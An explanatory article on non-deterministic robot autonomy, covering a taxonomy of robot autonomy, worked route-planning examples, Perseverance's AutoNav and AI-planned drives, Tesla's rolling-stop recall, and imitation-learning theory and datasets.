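# Non-deterministic robot autonomy: how choices made before a robot runs shape what it does on its own

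## What does "non-deterministic autonomy" mean?

Non-deterministic autonomy is the degree to which people leave a robot's behaviour unspecified before the robot starts operating. In human-robot interaction research, "autonomy" has usually meant only that nobody is steering the machine. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, proposed non-deterministic autonomy as one of six forms of robot autonomy and illustrated it with two navigating robots. One receives exact instructions (forward 1m, turn left, forward 1m) and has low non-deterministic autonomy, since it has no leeway to improve on its path or depart from it. The other is told only to navigate to a goal and has high non-deterministic autonomy, since it has to work out a path once it is running.

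Runtime is the period when the robot is operating. A designer is anyone who shapes the robot before runtime, including its programmers, the people who train it, and the people who collect its training data. An operator controls or supervises the robot during runtime. The robot with exact instructions runs a script, a fixed sequence of actions that does not depend on what the robot senses. The robot with a goal needs a planner, a program that computes a sequence of actions at runtime from the goal and a model of the surroundings. Any robot's way of choosing what to do is called its policy, a rule that maps what the robot senses to an action or to probabilities of actions.

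Non-deterministic autonomy is "the degree to which a robot's behavior is not specified prior ...". Kim and colleagues measure it on a single axis, from low to high, because only people can influence the robot's behaviour before runtime. Describing autonomy during runtime takes more than one axis, because both the robot and an operator can contribute to the behaviour.

Many designs fall between the two navigating robots. A designer could list waypoints and leave the path between them open, or write a script and add a rule that stops the robot when its bumper touches something. A robot can also score high without choosing its own purpose. The designers of the goal-seeking robot chose its exact destination and left only the route open.

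The definition does not mention training, which is harder to classify. No programmer writes a trained policy line by line, but people choose the data and the objective, and training has usually finished before anyone switches the robot on. It seems right to count behaviour fixed by training as specified before runtime, even when no single person could predict it.

### The taxonomy and the review behind it

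The category grew out of two conflicting findings. One study found that more autonomy leads people to trust a robot more, and another found that it leads them to trust it less. Kim and colleagues proposed that both results could be true because the studies used "autonomy" to mean different things. The first seemed to measure how little a human intervened, and the second seemed to measure the robot's cognitive capabilities.

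To learn what researchers mean by autonomy, they searched two conferences and two journals on human-robot interaction for items with a word beginning "auton" in the title, abstract or keywords, up to the end of July 2023. They excluded 262 publications in shorter formats, such as videos and extended abstracts, and kept 500 papers. In 238 of these, autonomy was only a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 16 mentioned autonomy only when summarising related work, and 11 dealt only with human autonomy. The remaining 235 papers defined autonomy, 98 explicitly and 137 implicitly. The team sorted the definitions into forms that it developed during the review. A paper could go into more than one form, so the counts below add up to 286.

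| Form | What it is the degree of | Illustration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Absence of a human operator's involvement at runtime | A robot vacuum that cleans an area without help | 178 |
| Shared | Joint intentional involvement of operator and robot at runtime | An arm that picks items off a shelf while a person sets its direction and speed | 49 |
| Cognitive | Cognitive action by the robot, such as reasoning, deciding and learning | A robot that tells right from wrong when it selects actions | 34 |
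| Non-deterministic | Absence of specification before runtime | A robot with a goal and no prescribed route | 18 |
| Physical | Physical action by the robot, including its freedom to move and its energy supply | A drone that recharges itself | 4 |
| Intentional | The robot's involvement at runtime in pursuing a goal that it represents | A game-playing robot that picks moves to improve its chance of winning | 3 |

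Operational autonomy accounts for about 76% of the papers with a definition and non-deterministic autonomy for about 8%. The smaller figure is rough because the annotators had to infer more than half of the definitions, and most papers had only one annotator. Four researchers annotated 40 papers together to agree on a procedure, but one person handled each of the other 460 unless the case looked ambiguous. If a paper contrasts "autonomous" with "teleoperated" on one page and with "scripted" on the next, an annotator could reasonably file it under either form. Still, a ratio of about ten to one is too large for such errors to erase. Kim and colleagues also assumed that any meaning intended in the 238 label-only papers was operational. If so, the gap is even wider.

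The 18 papers are linked largely by vocabulary. Researchers describe robots at the low end as "pre-programmed", "predefined" or "manually designed". Robots at the high end adapt in real time to their surroundings or to the people around them. So the idea already existed but had no name of its own. Kim led the work in the University of Chicago's human-robot interaction lab, and it received an Honorable Mention at the 2024 conference where it appeared, as Anthis (2024) noted in an announcement with the same title.

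### Why it is a separate form

If neither navigating robot has an operator after it is switched on, both have full operational autonomy. They differ only in when the route is decided. The designers of the scripted robot chose its route in advance, while the robot with the planner computes its route as it runs. A scale that counts human interventions at runtime gives both robots the same score, so the new category adds a way to distinguish them.

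Remote control is a more awkward case, because nobody specifies a remotely controlled robot's movements before runtime either. The operator decides on them as the situation develops. Taken literally, the definition would therefore give such a robot a high degree of non-deterministic autonomy, which is surely not the intent. Kim and colleagues do not discuss this case, but one of the descriptions they quote from the literature avoids the problem. In that description, the behaviour came from an algorithm reacting to sensor stimuli, not from a remote controller or an earlier script. The sensible reading is that non-deterministic autonomy concerns behaviour that people have not specified in advance and that the robot itself decides at runtime.

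Intentional autonomy is closer to non-deterministic autonomy, and Kim and colleagues expect the two to correlate strongly in practice. They define a robot as having intentional autonomy when it is oriented towards a goal and has some internal representation of that goal, rather than reaching it by accident. Their example of a robot that scores high on intentional autonomy but low on non-deterministic autonomy is one that heads for a specific location despite alternative rewards, following extensive instructions that people gave it before runtime.

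Such a robot might store the position of its charging dock and compare it with its own position several times a second. For every possible difference between the two, its programmers have written a response in a table, such as turning left when the dock is to the left. The robot represents its goal and corrects its course towards it, yet somebody chose every response beforehand. The example also shows a weakness in the distinction. A complete table and a good planner could produce the same action in every situation, so the difference between them must lie in whether anybody worked out the individual responses before runtime. Kim and colleagues concede that the programming determines the action in a given context either way, and that they do not know exactly how to measure the form of autonomy.

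The opposite combination also exists. Some researchers let a robot wander without direction or purpose to study how people react to it. Such a robot has full operational autonomy, but if it has no internal representation of a purpose, it has no intentional autonomy, and what it does next depends on chance, the wind or bystanders. Nobody has specified its path, but it is less clear whether the robot has decided that path in any meaningful sense. This doubt points to a second meaning that people often have in mind when they call a system non-deterministic.

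### Three meanings of one word

In technical use, a deterministic process is usually one that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. A robot's policy is deterministic if it assigns exactly one action *a* to each situation *s*, written *a* = π(*s*). A stochastic policy assigns probabilities to actions, written π(*a* | *s*), and the robot draws its action from them, so the same situation can lead to different actions. In this usage, "non-deterministic" means random. Kim and colleagues use the word in their taxonomy to mean that people have not specified the behaviour in advance, which readers from computer science can easily mistake for randomness.

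*Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (2007) defends a link between autonomy and randomness. It describes an agent that chooses among several policies in two steps. A deterministic component selects a policy from the current inputs, and a non-deterministic component can then replace that policy with another or block it so that none starts. In its account, autonomy requires both components. An agent with only the deterministic component would be a simple program, and one with only the non-deterministic component would behave chaotically and lack the rationality that autonomy requires.

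A stricter definition would call behaviour non-deterministic only if true randomness makes it impossible to reproduce. Many robots that make "random" choices would not qualify, because computers commonly generate random numbers with a formula. Anyone who knows the formula's starting value can reproduce the robot's behaviour by running the formula again and feeding the robot the same sensor readings. To qualify, a robot would need a physical source of chance, such as electronic noise or radioactive decay.

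People can design a robot that meets the stricter standard, though this can look like a contradiction because designing something seems to mean settling what it will do, and this robot does things that nobody can have settled. The makers of a roulette wheel settle the range of outcomes and the odds, but they design the wheel so that no one can reproduce a spin. A roboticist could do the same with a stochastic policy, but could not design the particular action the robot will take on a given occasion.

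A third meaning appears in robotics teaching. In *Automation and Autonomy*, the slides for a chapter of her textbook *Introduction to AI Robotics*, Murphy (2019) applies "non-deterministic" to a system that is too complex to model deterministically. She lists this among the features that distinguish autonomy from automation. *Automation vs Autonomy*, a set of lecture notes, describes the non-deterministic case as one where "seemingly" the same inputs have many possible outputs, sometimes because the inputs are noisy or numerous. The notes give the example of walking down a corridor.

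The word "seemingly" matters because two trips down a corridor may look identical to an observer and still differ in the light, the grip of the floor and the exact position of a trolley. A robot with no random element in its program can behave differently on the two trips because its sensors register those differences. The robot is non-deterministic only in the observer's model, which is too coarse to predict what it will do. This still affects how engineers check the robot. According to the notes, they can prove that a deterministic system is correct, but a non-deterministic one requires statistical testing, with many trials and a success rate.

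A slightly extended version of the taxonomy's navigation example shows how the three meanings differ. The floor is a grid of one-metre squares, and the goal lies one square ahead of the robot and one to the left. The script takes the robot there. A second robot has a planner that considers every route on the grid and picks the shortest, breaking ties by the fewest turns. The two shortest routes are both two metres long. Driving ahead and then left takes one turn, while driving left and then ahead takes two. The planner picks the route with one turn, so on an empty floor the two robots make exactly the same movements.

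If there is a box on the square ahead, the scripted robot drives into it. The planning robot, if its sensors detect the box, turns left, drives a metre, turns right and drives another metre. No designer wrote that sequence down, and perhaps no designer ever thought of a box in that place. The behaviour is therefore non-deterministic in the sense used by Kim and colleagues, whose own example of a high degree is a robot that finds its optimal path at runtime. Yet the planner returns the same route every time the box is in the same place, so its behaviour is not random. It is also simple enough to work out in advance with pencil and paper. A fully deterministic planner can thus have a high degree of non-deterministic autonomy.

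A robot can also be random or unpredictable with little non-deterministic autonomy. If a robot uses a physical noise source to choose between two scripts, nobody can reproduce its choice, but its non-deterministic autonomy is low because its designers wrote every movement it can make. If the scripted robot is on loose gravel, its commands are still fixed and free of chance, but where it ends up depends on thousands of stones, and no practical model will predict that. "Stochastic" is the better word for a policy that involves chance, and "unpredictable" for a robot whose behavior an observer's model can't predict. "Non-deterministic autonomy" can then refer to what people have not specified.

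### What later work has done with the category

Kim and colleagues ended by asking others to extend and criticise the taxonomy, but non-deterministic autonomy seems to have had little uptake so far. In *Toward RAPS*, Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues (2024) built a fifteen-item questionnaire to measure how autonomous people perceive a robot to be. They based its structure on an older definition of autonomy by Beer, Fisk and Rogers, and they state that it captures four of the taxonomy's six forms: cognitive, physical, intentional and operational. Shared and non-deterministic autonomy are missing. Several items come close to the latter, such as whether the robot can plan according to changes in its surroundings or makes its own choices, but none measures how much people had specified beforehand.

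Their first trial, with 76 participants, gives some reason to think the omission matters. A remote robot collected resources in a game and either asked the participant what to collect next, asked for confirmation of its own choice, or announced its choice. On a seven-point scale, perceived autonomy rose from 4.1 when the robot asked what to collect to 4.9 when it announced its choice. In every condition, the experimenters had decided in advance how the robot would speak. The ratings therefore followed how independent the robot sounded, and a questionnaire of this kind cannot measure how much of the behaviour was specified.

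Other work still uses the operational meaning. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of studies that use large language models, sorts its material by operator involvement into teleoperation, semi-autonomy and full autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) bases its own definition for software agents on the broad robotics notion of operating for a long time without a human operator. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a Cambridge University Press textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, defines autonomy as a robot's capacity to perceive its environment and act in pursuit of its objectives without direct external guidance. The textbook says robots need autonomy partly because nobody can specify everything in advance, but it does not treat specification as a dimension of autonomy.

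Others have drawn much the same distinction under different names, some of them earlier. *The Start Button Problem*, a 2025 paper on human responsibility for what computers do, reports a version that Johnson and Verdicchio proposed in 2017. They call a computational artefact automated if its execution is entirely established in advance, and autonomous if its execution takes shape in real time from environmental inputs. By this test, the scripted robot is automated and the planning robot is autonomous. But the test has only two classes, whereas Kim and colleagues use a scale, and it would put the script with a bumper rule in the same class as a robot that plans its whole day.

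van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, add something that a single scale cannot express. They ask whether the constraints that designers fix determine the content of a robot's behaviour or only its form. Prescriptive rules determine the content. Sufficiently general heuristics determine only the form, and leave open which goals the robot will set itself along the way and which skills it will acquire. A robot that finds its own strategy for an assigned task has autonomy of a lower level in their scheme than one that also divides the task into sub-goals of its own, and above both they place robots with the standing assignment to learn as much as they can. All three would sit towards the high end of non-deterministic autonomy. Yet their designers have left very different things open: movements in one case, intermediate goals in another, and in the last case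 most of what the robot will ever be able to do. How much is unspecified and what is unspecified are separate matters, and the taxonomy's axis registers only how much.

It also leaves out who did the specifying. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, describe the taxonomy as based on the user's involvement before and during operation. Kim and colleagues wrote of human involvement, and the difference matters because the human who programs a household robot is rarely the one who lives with it. In an experiment on this difference, Yang and colleagues described four versions of the same household robot to 21 people: one fully autonomous under the manufacturer's program, one that the user teaches, one that a hired professional steers remotely, and one that the user steers. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they would feel in control of each.

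In the statistical model, the user-taught autonomous robot was rated 0.87 points below the robot that the user steers, the professionally steered robot 2.00 below, and the manufacturer's autonomous robot 1.88 below. Autonomy and third-party involvement each lowered the rating, but the two together lowered it by less than their sum because of an interaction of 0.98 in the other direction. Participants apparently minded a stranger's decisions about equally whether the stranger programmed them beforehand or made them live.

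The sample was small, with participants all from one American university and aged 18 to 34, and nobody used a real robot. The experiment also had a confound directly relevant to non-deterministic autonomy. According to the descriptions, the manufacturer's robot could start chores without a command if it perceived a need, while the user-taught robot worked from the user's demonstrations and the user could take over with a controller. The robots therefore differed in who specified the behaviour, how much was specified and how easily the user could step in. The experiment cannot show how much each difference contributed to the ratings.

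## What do designers fix when they write a robot's behaviour by hand?

Programmers who write a robot's behaviour by hand can either list its movements in advance or write a program that works them out at runtime. Four common forms are the script, the state machine, the set of reactive rules and the planner. A small task shows how much each form leaves the robot to decide. A robot has to cross a courtyard laid out as a three-by-three grid, moving one square north, south, east or west at a time. It starts at the western end of the centre row, and its goal is at the eastern end. On some days somebody leaves a crate on the square between them.

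| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North row | Paving | Gravel | Paving |
| Centre row | Start | Paving, sometimes with a crate on it | Goal (paving) |
| South row | Grass | Grass | Grass |

### Four ways to cross a courtyard

The script for this task has two commands, each to drive one square east. The designer chose the whole route, and at runtime the robot only makes small corrections to its motors. If there is a crate in the way, the robot drives into it, like the scripted robot in the earlier example with a box, and adding a camera would make no difference.

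A state machine adds branches. The designer lists the robot's possible states, gives each one an action, and specifies which sensor or clock readings move the robot from one state to another. If *q* is the current state and *o* is the current reading, the next state is *q*′ = δ(*q*, *o*), and the designer writes out the function δ in full. Three states would be enough for the courtyard. In the "driving" state, the robot heads east. If it detects something ahead, it changes to "waiting" and stands still. If the square clears within thirty seconds, it goes back to driving. Otherwise, it changes to "detouring" and runs a short script: north, east, east, south.

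This robot gets round the crate by driving over the gravel. It decides at runtime when to change state, so nobody knows in advance on which days it will take the detour. But the designer scripted every movement it can make, including the detour, so if somebody leaves a second crate on the gravel, the robot drives into it.

Reactive rules connect what the robot senses to what it does, without a stored sequence of moves. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his students built wheeled and legged robots that worked this way. He arranged the rules in layers that ran at the same time. A low layer kept the robot from hitting things, and higher layers set where it went.

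Two layers are enough for the courtyard. The upper layer points the robot east while the goal lies further east, and otherwise straight towards the goal. The lower layer checks the next square in that direction. If that square is blocked, the robot steps to its left, or to its right if the left is blocked too. With the crate in place, the robot steps north, drives east over the gravel, drives east again, finds the goal directly to the south and drives there. The state machine made the same four moves, but here the designer did not write them as a sequence.

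A second crate on the gravel traps the robot in a loop. The robot steps north as before, but now the second crate blocks its way east. It cannot go left, because the courtyard ends there, so it steps right, which takes it back to the start. There the first crate blocks the way east, so it steps north again. It will go back and forth until its battery runs out, even though the grass to the south is clear. The same two rules produce both the detour the designer intended and this loop, which the designer surely did not intend.

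A planner compares whole routes before the robot moves. Its designer writes a format for the map, a list of permitted moves, a cost for each kind of square and a search procedure. The cost of a path *p* is the sum of the costs of the squares it enters, *J*(*p*) = Σ *c*(*s*), and the procedure returns the path with the lowest total. Suppose paving costs 1, grass costs 2, gravel costs 3, and a square with a crate has infinite cost. With no crates, the direct route costs 1 + 1 = 2. With the crate in the middle, the northern route costs 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the southern route costs 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the robot goes north. With a second crate on the gravel, it takes the southern route, which the reactive robot never found.

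If the designer worries about wheel wear and raises the cost of gravel from 3 to 5, the northern route costs 8. The southern route still costs 7, so the robot crosses the grass. The designer did not specify the route and may never have seen this courtyard. The robot goes north if the gravel cost is below 4 and south if it is above 4. At exactly 4 the routes tie, and a tie-breaking rule that the designer also wrote determines which one the robot takes.

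The designer of a planner therefore fixes what makes one path better than another, but leaves the choice of path to the planner. How much a particular cost matters depends on the situation. When there is no crate, the robot drives straight across regardless of the cost assigned to gravel, so changing that cost would make no noticeable difference.

### Decisions outside the program

Designers also shape behaviour through decisions made outside the planner. The planner routes around the crate only if the robot's sensors detect it and its software marks the square as blocked. Suppose the software recognises only people, vehicles and crates, and somebody has left a garden hose across the paving. The planner treats the paving as clear, and the robot drives over the hose. A designer could instead have the robot treat anything above a certain height as an obstacle. It would then avoid objects that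 nobody had listed, but it might also avoid tall grass that it could drive through.

The robot's body matters in the same way. If large wheels make gravel harmless, the designer has no reason to penalise it more than paving. The safe speed limit depends on the range of the sensors. A robot travelling at speed *v* that brakes with deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, it needs half a metre to stop from 1 metre per second, but 2 metres from twice that speed. If its sensors can detect a crate only 1.5 metres ahead, the faster robot will hit an unmapped crate, however good its planner is.

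### Perseverance's drives on Mars

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, is a full-scale example of these choices. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) runs the rover. The communication lag between Earth and Mars rules out steering it live, as JPL wrote in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), so people send it a plan and see the results later. The rover has been switched on since 2021, but engineers keep sending it new instructions, settings and software. It therefore makes more sense to treat each drive as its own runtime than to treat the whole period as one, and to count everything people send before a drive as part of the specification.

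*Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) describes drive modes that leave different amounts of decision-making to the rover and its navigation system, AutoNav. In unguarded mode, the rover follows the path sent from Earth without using a terrain map to predict hazards. In guarded mode, it maps the terrain and stops before a hazard, much like a state machine that has a state for waiting but none for taking a detour. In AVOID_ALL mode, it finds its own way around hazards.

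An unguarded drive is the closest the rover comes to following a script, but even then it usually compares successive camera images to measure how far it has actually moved, so it can compensate when its wheels slip. Drives with neither this measurement nor terrain mapping made up only about 1% of the distance driven up to September 2024.

For a long AutoNav drive, people first draw waypoints on orbital images, along with zones the rover must stay inside or avoid. The rover photographs the ground with pairs of cameras and builds a three-dimensional map. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*, the software examines terrain up to 15 metres ahead. It compares the trade-offs between possible routes, according to GPS Daily's *Perseverance rover cleared for long distance Mars exploration*, and steers the wheels along the one it selects.

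The safety assessment depends on where each wheel could end up after a short movement, usually about a metre. The software allows for slip, so the area of possible wheel positions is larger on slopes where it predicts more slip. It then predicts how far a wheel could drop and how much clearance there would be under the rover's belly. Route weighing works like the costs in the courtyard, but the safety limits work more like the crate, because no advantage elsewhere can make up for breaking one. If AutoNav finds no acceptable path, the rover stops and people have to look at the problem.

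Engineers choose the limits, and Verma and colleagues report how they changed them.

| Setting | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest tilt that AutoNav may plan for | 16° | 20° in April 2024, then 24° in August 2024 |
| Clearance AutoNav requires under the belly | 25 cm | 20 cm |
| Slip at which an AutoNav drive stops | 60% | Up to 80%, depending on the local terrain |
| Measured tilt at which a drive stops | 25° | Unchanged |

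The earlier values had worked for three years. In March 2024 the rover entered rougher ground, and several drives ended because AutoNav could find no path that met its limits. People took over the route planning for about two months and sent the rover only as far as they could safely see. The 35 drives they planned averaged 43 metres per Martian day, compared with 130 metres for the mission's 143 AutoNav drives. This comparison probably exaggerates AutoNav's advantage, because people were planning routes on ground where AutoNav had already failed, and most of the AutoNav drives were on easier terrain.

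A later episode is closer to the gravel example. In August 2024 the rover began to climb towards the rim of Jezero Crater, and its first two uphill drives stopped short, mainly because the slope exceeded the planning limit. The engineers ran thousands of simulated drives and raised the limit from 20° to 24°. After that, none of the drives that Verma and colleagues report ended for lack of a path, although some ended early because the wheels slipped too much. Raising the limit made paths available that AutoNav used to reject, without anyone writing a new route up the hill.

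They kept the separate limit of 25°, which the rover checks against its measured tilt eight times a second. The planning limit restricts which paths the rover will attempt, and the measured limit stops it if the ground differs from the prediction.

AutoNav detects large rocks and steep slopes but does not detect sand on its own, as Verma explained in NASA's *First Multiple-Sol Drive*, so people mark sandy areas as keep-out zones. The rover's estimate of its own position gets less certain the farther it drives, and it enlarges each zone to match. This can narrow a usable corridor by tens of metres.

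### How much of the driving is autonomous?

On 11 October 2026, Perseverance set the record for the greatest distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026). According to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*, the rover had driven 45.22 km and relied on AutoNav for about 90% of that distance, compared with about 5% for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity. In The Tribune's *NASA's Perseverance rover breaks record for off-planet driving on Mars*, project manager Steven Lee describes the 90% as driven "with no human intervention".

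The 90% figure is probably too high as a measure of how often the rover chose its own path. Verma and colleagues' total of over 90% includes AVOID_ALL drives (75.1% of the distance in September 2024), guarded drives (0.6%), and unguarded drives during which the rover was mapping the terrain (15.3%). On these unguarded drives, the rover built a map but followed the path sent from Earth. They count towards operational autonomy because no operator was steering the rover live. The 75% is a better figure for non-deterministic autonomy, because on AVOID_ALL drives the rover could steer round hazards.

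That share has hardly changed. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) give 75.3% for AVOID_ALL and 23.4% for unguarded driving in *Roving on the Edge*, which covers drives up to 11 December 2025, when the commanded distance was about 42.3 km. Even if the rover had steered itself for every metre since, the share would have reached only about 77% by the time of the record. The articles about the record do not break their 90% down by drive mode, but JPL's broader definition would explain the higher figure.

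The 75% figure is a limited measure because it counts distance driven in a mode, and on an open plain the rover may have little reason to leave the line between two waypoints. People also chose the waypoints and zones for those drives. A better measure would compare the path the rover took with the path people would have commanded, but neither paper reports this comparison.

Even by the stricter count, Perseverance steers itself far more than its predecessors did, largely because of its hardware. Curiosity, which landed in 2012, had to stop to work out its path (Robotics Center, *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars*, 2026). Perseverance has a second computer with a dedicated image processor, so it can analyse the terrain while it drives. Maimone and colleagues report an effective speed of 93 metres per hour in AVOID_ALL mode and 82 in unguarded mode. Verma and colleagues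 say that the team often chooses autonomous driving because it doesn't slow the rover down. On its longest single-day drive, in June 2025, the rover covered 403 of 411.7 metres in AVOID_ALL mode. The designers' decision to add a processor before launch thus affected how much of the route later planners were willing to leave to the rover.

### When a machine writes the waypoints

In December 2025, JPL used Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic, to choose the waypoints specified in advance for two drives by the Perseverance rover. The model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints along it. JPL's engineers checked the commands on a virtual replica of the rover, and Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

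Accounts differ on how much people contributed to the route. JPL says it was made "without the input of human route planners" and that the AI used the same imagery and data as those planners. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports more human involvement. JPL's engineers supplied the model with data and experience from years of driving, and reviewers made minor changes to its route. In one narrow corridor, the reviewers divided the route more finely, using ground-level images that Claude had not seen and that showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. Anthropic has an interest in making its model look capable, so its admission that people corrected the route deserves some weight. The AI seems to have drafted the waypoints, and people revised and approved them.

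The rover still chose its own path between waypoints, as usual. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the paths the rover was considering, and a NASA map shows the AI-planned route and the route actually driven as separate lines. Mission staff can also use the tool behind JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* to examine why the rover chose one path over the others.

These drives are hard to place in Kim and colleagues' taxonomy, which classifies non-deterministic autonomy under human involvement before runtime but defines it only by whether the behaviour was specified. When people choose the waypoints, the two criteria agree. On the December drives, people specified less, but the rover received the same kind of list as on any other day. It would be odd to say that the rover became more autonomous because the list had a different author on Earth. If the system includes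 both Claude and the rover, however, it did choose more of its own route, although it did so before the drive and people could overrule its choices. Any claim about how much a robot decides for itself therefore depends on what counts as part of the robot.

### The rolling stop

Hand-written rules can also set behaviour that designers later have to withdraw. In October 2020 Tesla released "rolling stop" to a limited group of drivers testing its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software. The feature let a car pass through an all-way-stop intersection, where every driver has to stop, at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h). Tesla listed the conditions in a recall filing to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022).

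The car would come to a complete stop unless all seven conditions held. The feature had to be enabled in the car's settings, the car had to be approaching an all-way stop, and it had to be travelling below 5.6 miles per hour. The system had to detect no relevant moving cars near the intersection and no relevant pedestrians or bicyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road entering the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

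People at Tesla decided that a car could roll through a stop sign when the way seemed clear, and they chose the speeds, kinds of road and types of road user to check for. At runtime the car determined only whether those conditions held. Some of them still left room for error, because whether a pedestrian was "relevant" or visibility "sufficient" depended on other parts of the software. The filing does not define either word.

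Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, decided on 20 January to disable the feature, and recalled 53,822 vehicles. The company could fix them with an over-the-air software update. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries related to the feature. Its filing estimated that 100% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, which makes sense because the behaviour was working as designed.

Stop signs remained a problem after Tesla removed the rule. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the Beta software, and the notice again listed failing to stop completely as an example of unsafe behaviour, as Fortune reported in *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (2023). Even without a rule that permits rolling through, a car can fail to stop if it misses the sign or misjudges how far away it is. If the car's driving comes from a learned policy, the designer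 may have no single rule to delete.

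## How does training data shape what a robot does?

Designers usually change a learned policy by changing its data and training it again. The most direct kind of data is a demonstration, a recording of a person doing the task that pairs what the robot's sensors registered with what the person did next. Imitation learning trains a policy on these recordings. In its simplest version, behaviour cloning, people record demonstrations, a computer fits a policy to them, and the robot runs that policy.

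### From recordings to a policy

The policy is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, θ. The computer searches for the θ that makes the demonstrated actions as likely as possible by maximising the sum Σ log π(*a* | *s*; θ) over all recorded pairs of a situation *s* and an action *a*. Because of the logarithm, a policy scores very badly if it gives a demonstrated action a probability near zero.

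Suppose the designer of the courtyard robot drops the planner and its costs, puts the crate in the middle, and records 100 people steering the robot around it. Seventy go north over the gravel and thirty go south over the grass. If *p* is the policy's probability of going north, training maximizes the log-probability of these choices, 70 log *p* + 30 log(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 0.7. The policy therefore reproduces the proportions in the recordings, though a separate setting determines whether the robot chooses its route at random with those probabilities or always takes the more likely one. There is no longer a gravel cost to adjust, so a designer worried about the wheels would have to recruit different drivers or discard some recordings.

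The kind of policy also matters. Suppose the robot can steer at any angle, and half the drivers pass the crate at 45 degrees to the left and half at 45 degrees to the right. A policy that outputs a single heading and minimises its average squared error would drive straight into the crate, which no driver did. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a robot model from the American start-up Physical Intelligence, warns of such averaging when recordings differ in strategy and quality. Many recent models, including this one, can represent several courses of action, so they can make left and right likely and straight ahead very unlikely.

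### Why small errors grow

People who do a task well make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of recovering from one. A policy that steers slightly wrong can take the robot somewhere no demonstrator went. The policy's next action is more likely to be wrong there, which can take the robot even further from the training data.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates a result by Ross and Bagnell that limits how much worse a robot can do than the expert it imitates. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the robot's policy departs from the expert's action in the situations the expert encounters. If *J* is the expected total cost, then *J*(robot) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε. Roughly, *T* is squared because the robot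 has *T* chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and that mistake can raise the total cost by up to *T*.

With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the bound *T*²ε is 10. A robot that gets every step wrong after its first mistake would get 4.9 steps wrong on average, about half the bound. Few runs are close to that average, because the robot makes no mistakes in about nine runs out of ten and gets about half the steps wrong on average in the rest. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the bound to 40. A robot can't get more steps wrong than the task has, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of *T* and *T*²ε. At this error rate, *T* is smaller when the task is longer than 1,000 steps.

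Ross and colleagues' remedy is to let the robot make its mistakes during training. Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), starts by fitting a policy to ordinary demonstrations. The robot runs the policy, and an expert labels each situation the robot reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The algorithm adds these pairs to the earlier data, fits a new policy to all of it, and repeats the cycle. At the end, the designers keep the policy that does best in validation.

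With DAgger, the extra cost grows roughly with *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. If *u* is 1, the same error rate and task length give an extra cost of 0.1 instead of 10. This comparison slightly favors DAgger, because ε now means the error rate in situations the robot itself reaches, where an error rate of 0.001 may be much harder to achieve.

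It also matters whether mistakes can be undone. If the robot drifts five centimetres off its path, an expert can quickly steer it back, and *u* is small. If it drops a glass, no expert can help, and every remaining step can fail. In that case *u* grows with *T*, so the total error again grows with the square of *T*. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* confirms that, in the worst case, methods that query an expert during training cannot improve on behaviour cloning.

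A policy outputs an action even in a situation unlike any in its training data. Training determines that action, although no demonstrator chose it. DAgger's labels increase the number of situations for which someone has chosen an action.

### The choices behind a dataset

When people collect demonstrations to train a robot, they choose who demonstrates, where and with which objects, and what the equipment records. In *PanTact* (2026), a robot had to pick up a small object and then clasp a bulky one between its arms. The team recorded 100 demonstrations and deliberately varied the position of the table, the goal and the starting posture. One version of the system succeeded in 17 of 20 trials and another in 16 of 20. A comparison system that followed only the commanded hand positions consistently failed to support the bulky object, because it left the posture of the arms unspecified. A demonstrator's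 good posture helps only if the system records it and passes it on to the controller.

Filtering can change a dataset in unintended ways. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), people demonstrated tasks with a hand-held gripper, and software reconstructed the gripper's movements from its camera's video. The team discarded recordings when the reconstruction failed. When everybody worked in one place, it discarded 2% of the recordings of pouring water and 0.5% of those of positioning a computer mouse. Across 32 places, the figures were 11% and 13%. The software has trouble in surroundings with little visual texture, so the filter probably removed more recordings from plain rooms than from cluttered ones.

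Simulation gives designers more control over the variety in training data. In a technique called domain randomisation, they randomly change the floor's friction, the weight of objects, the lighting and the camera position between practice runs. They hope that real-world conditions will then fall within the range covered in training. The designers still choose which quantities vary and how widely, so a robot trained only on friction levels between those of dry concrete and polished wood gets no practice on ice.

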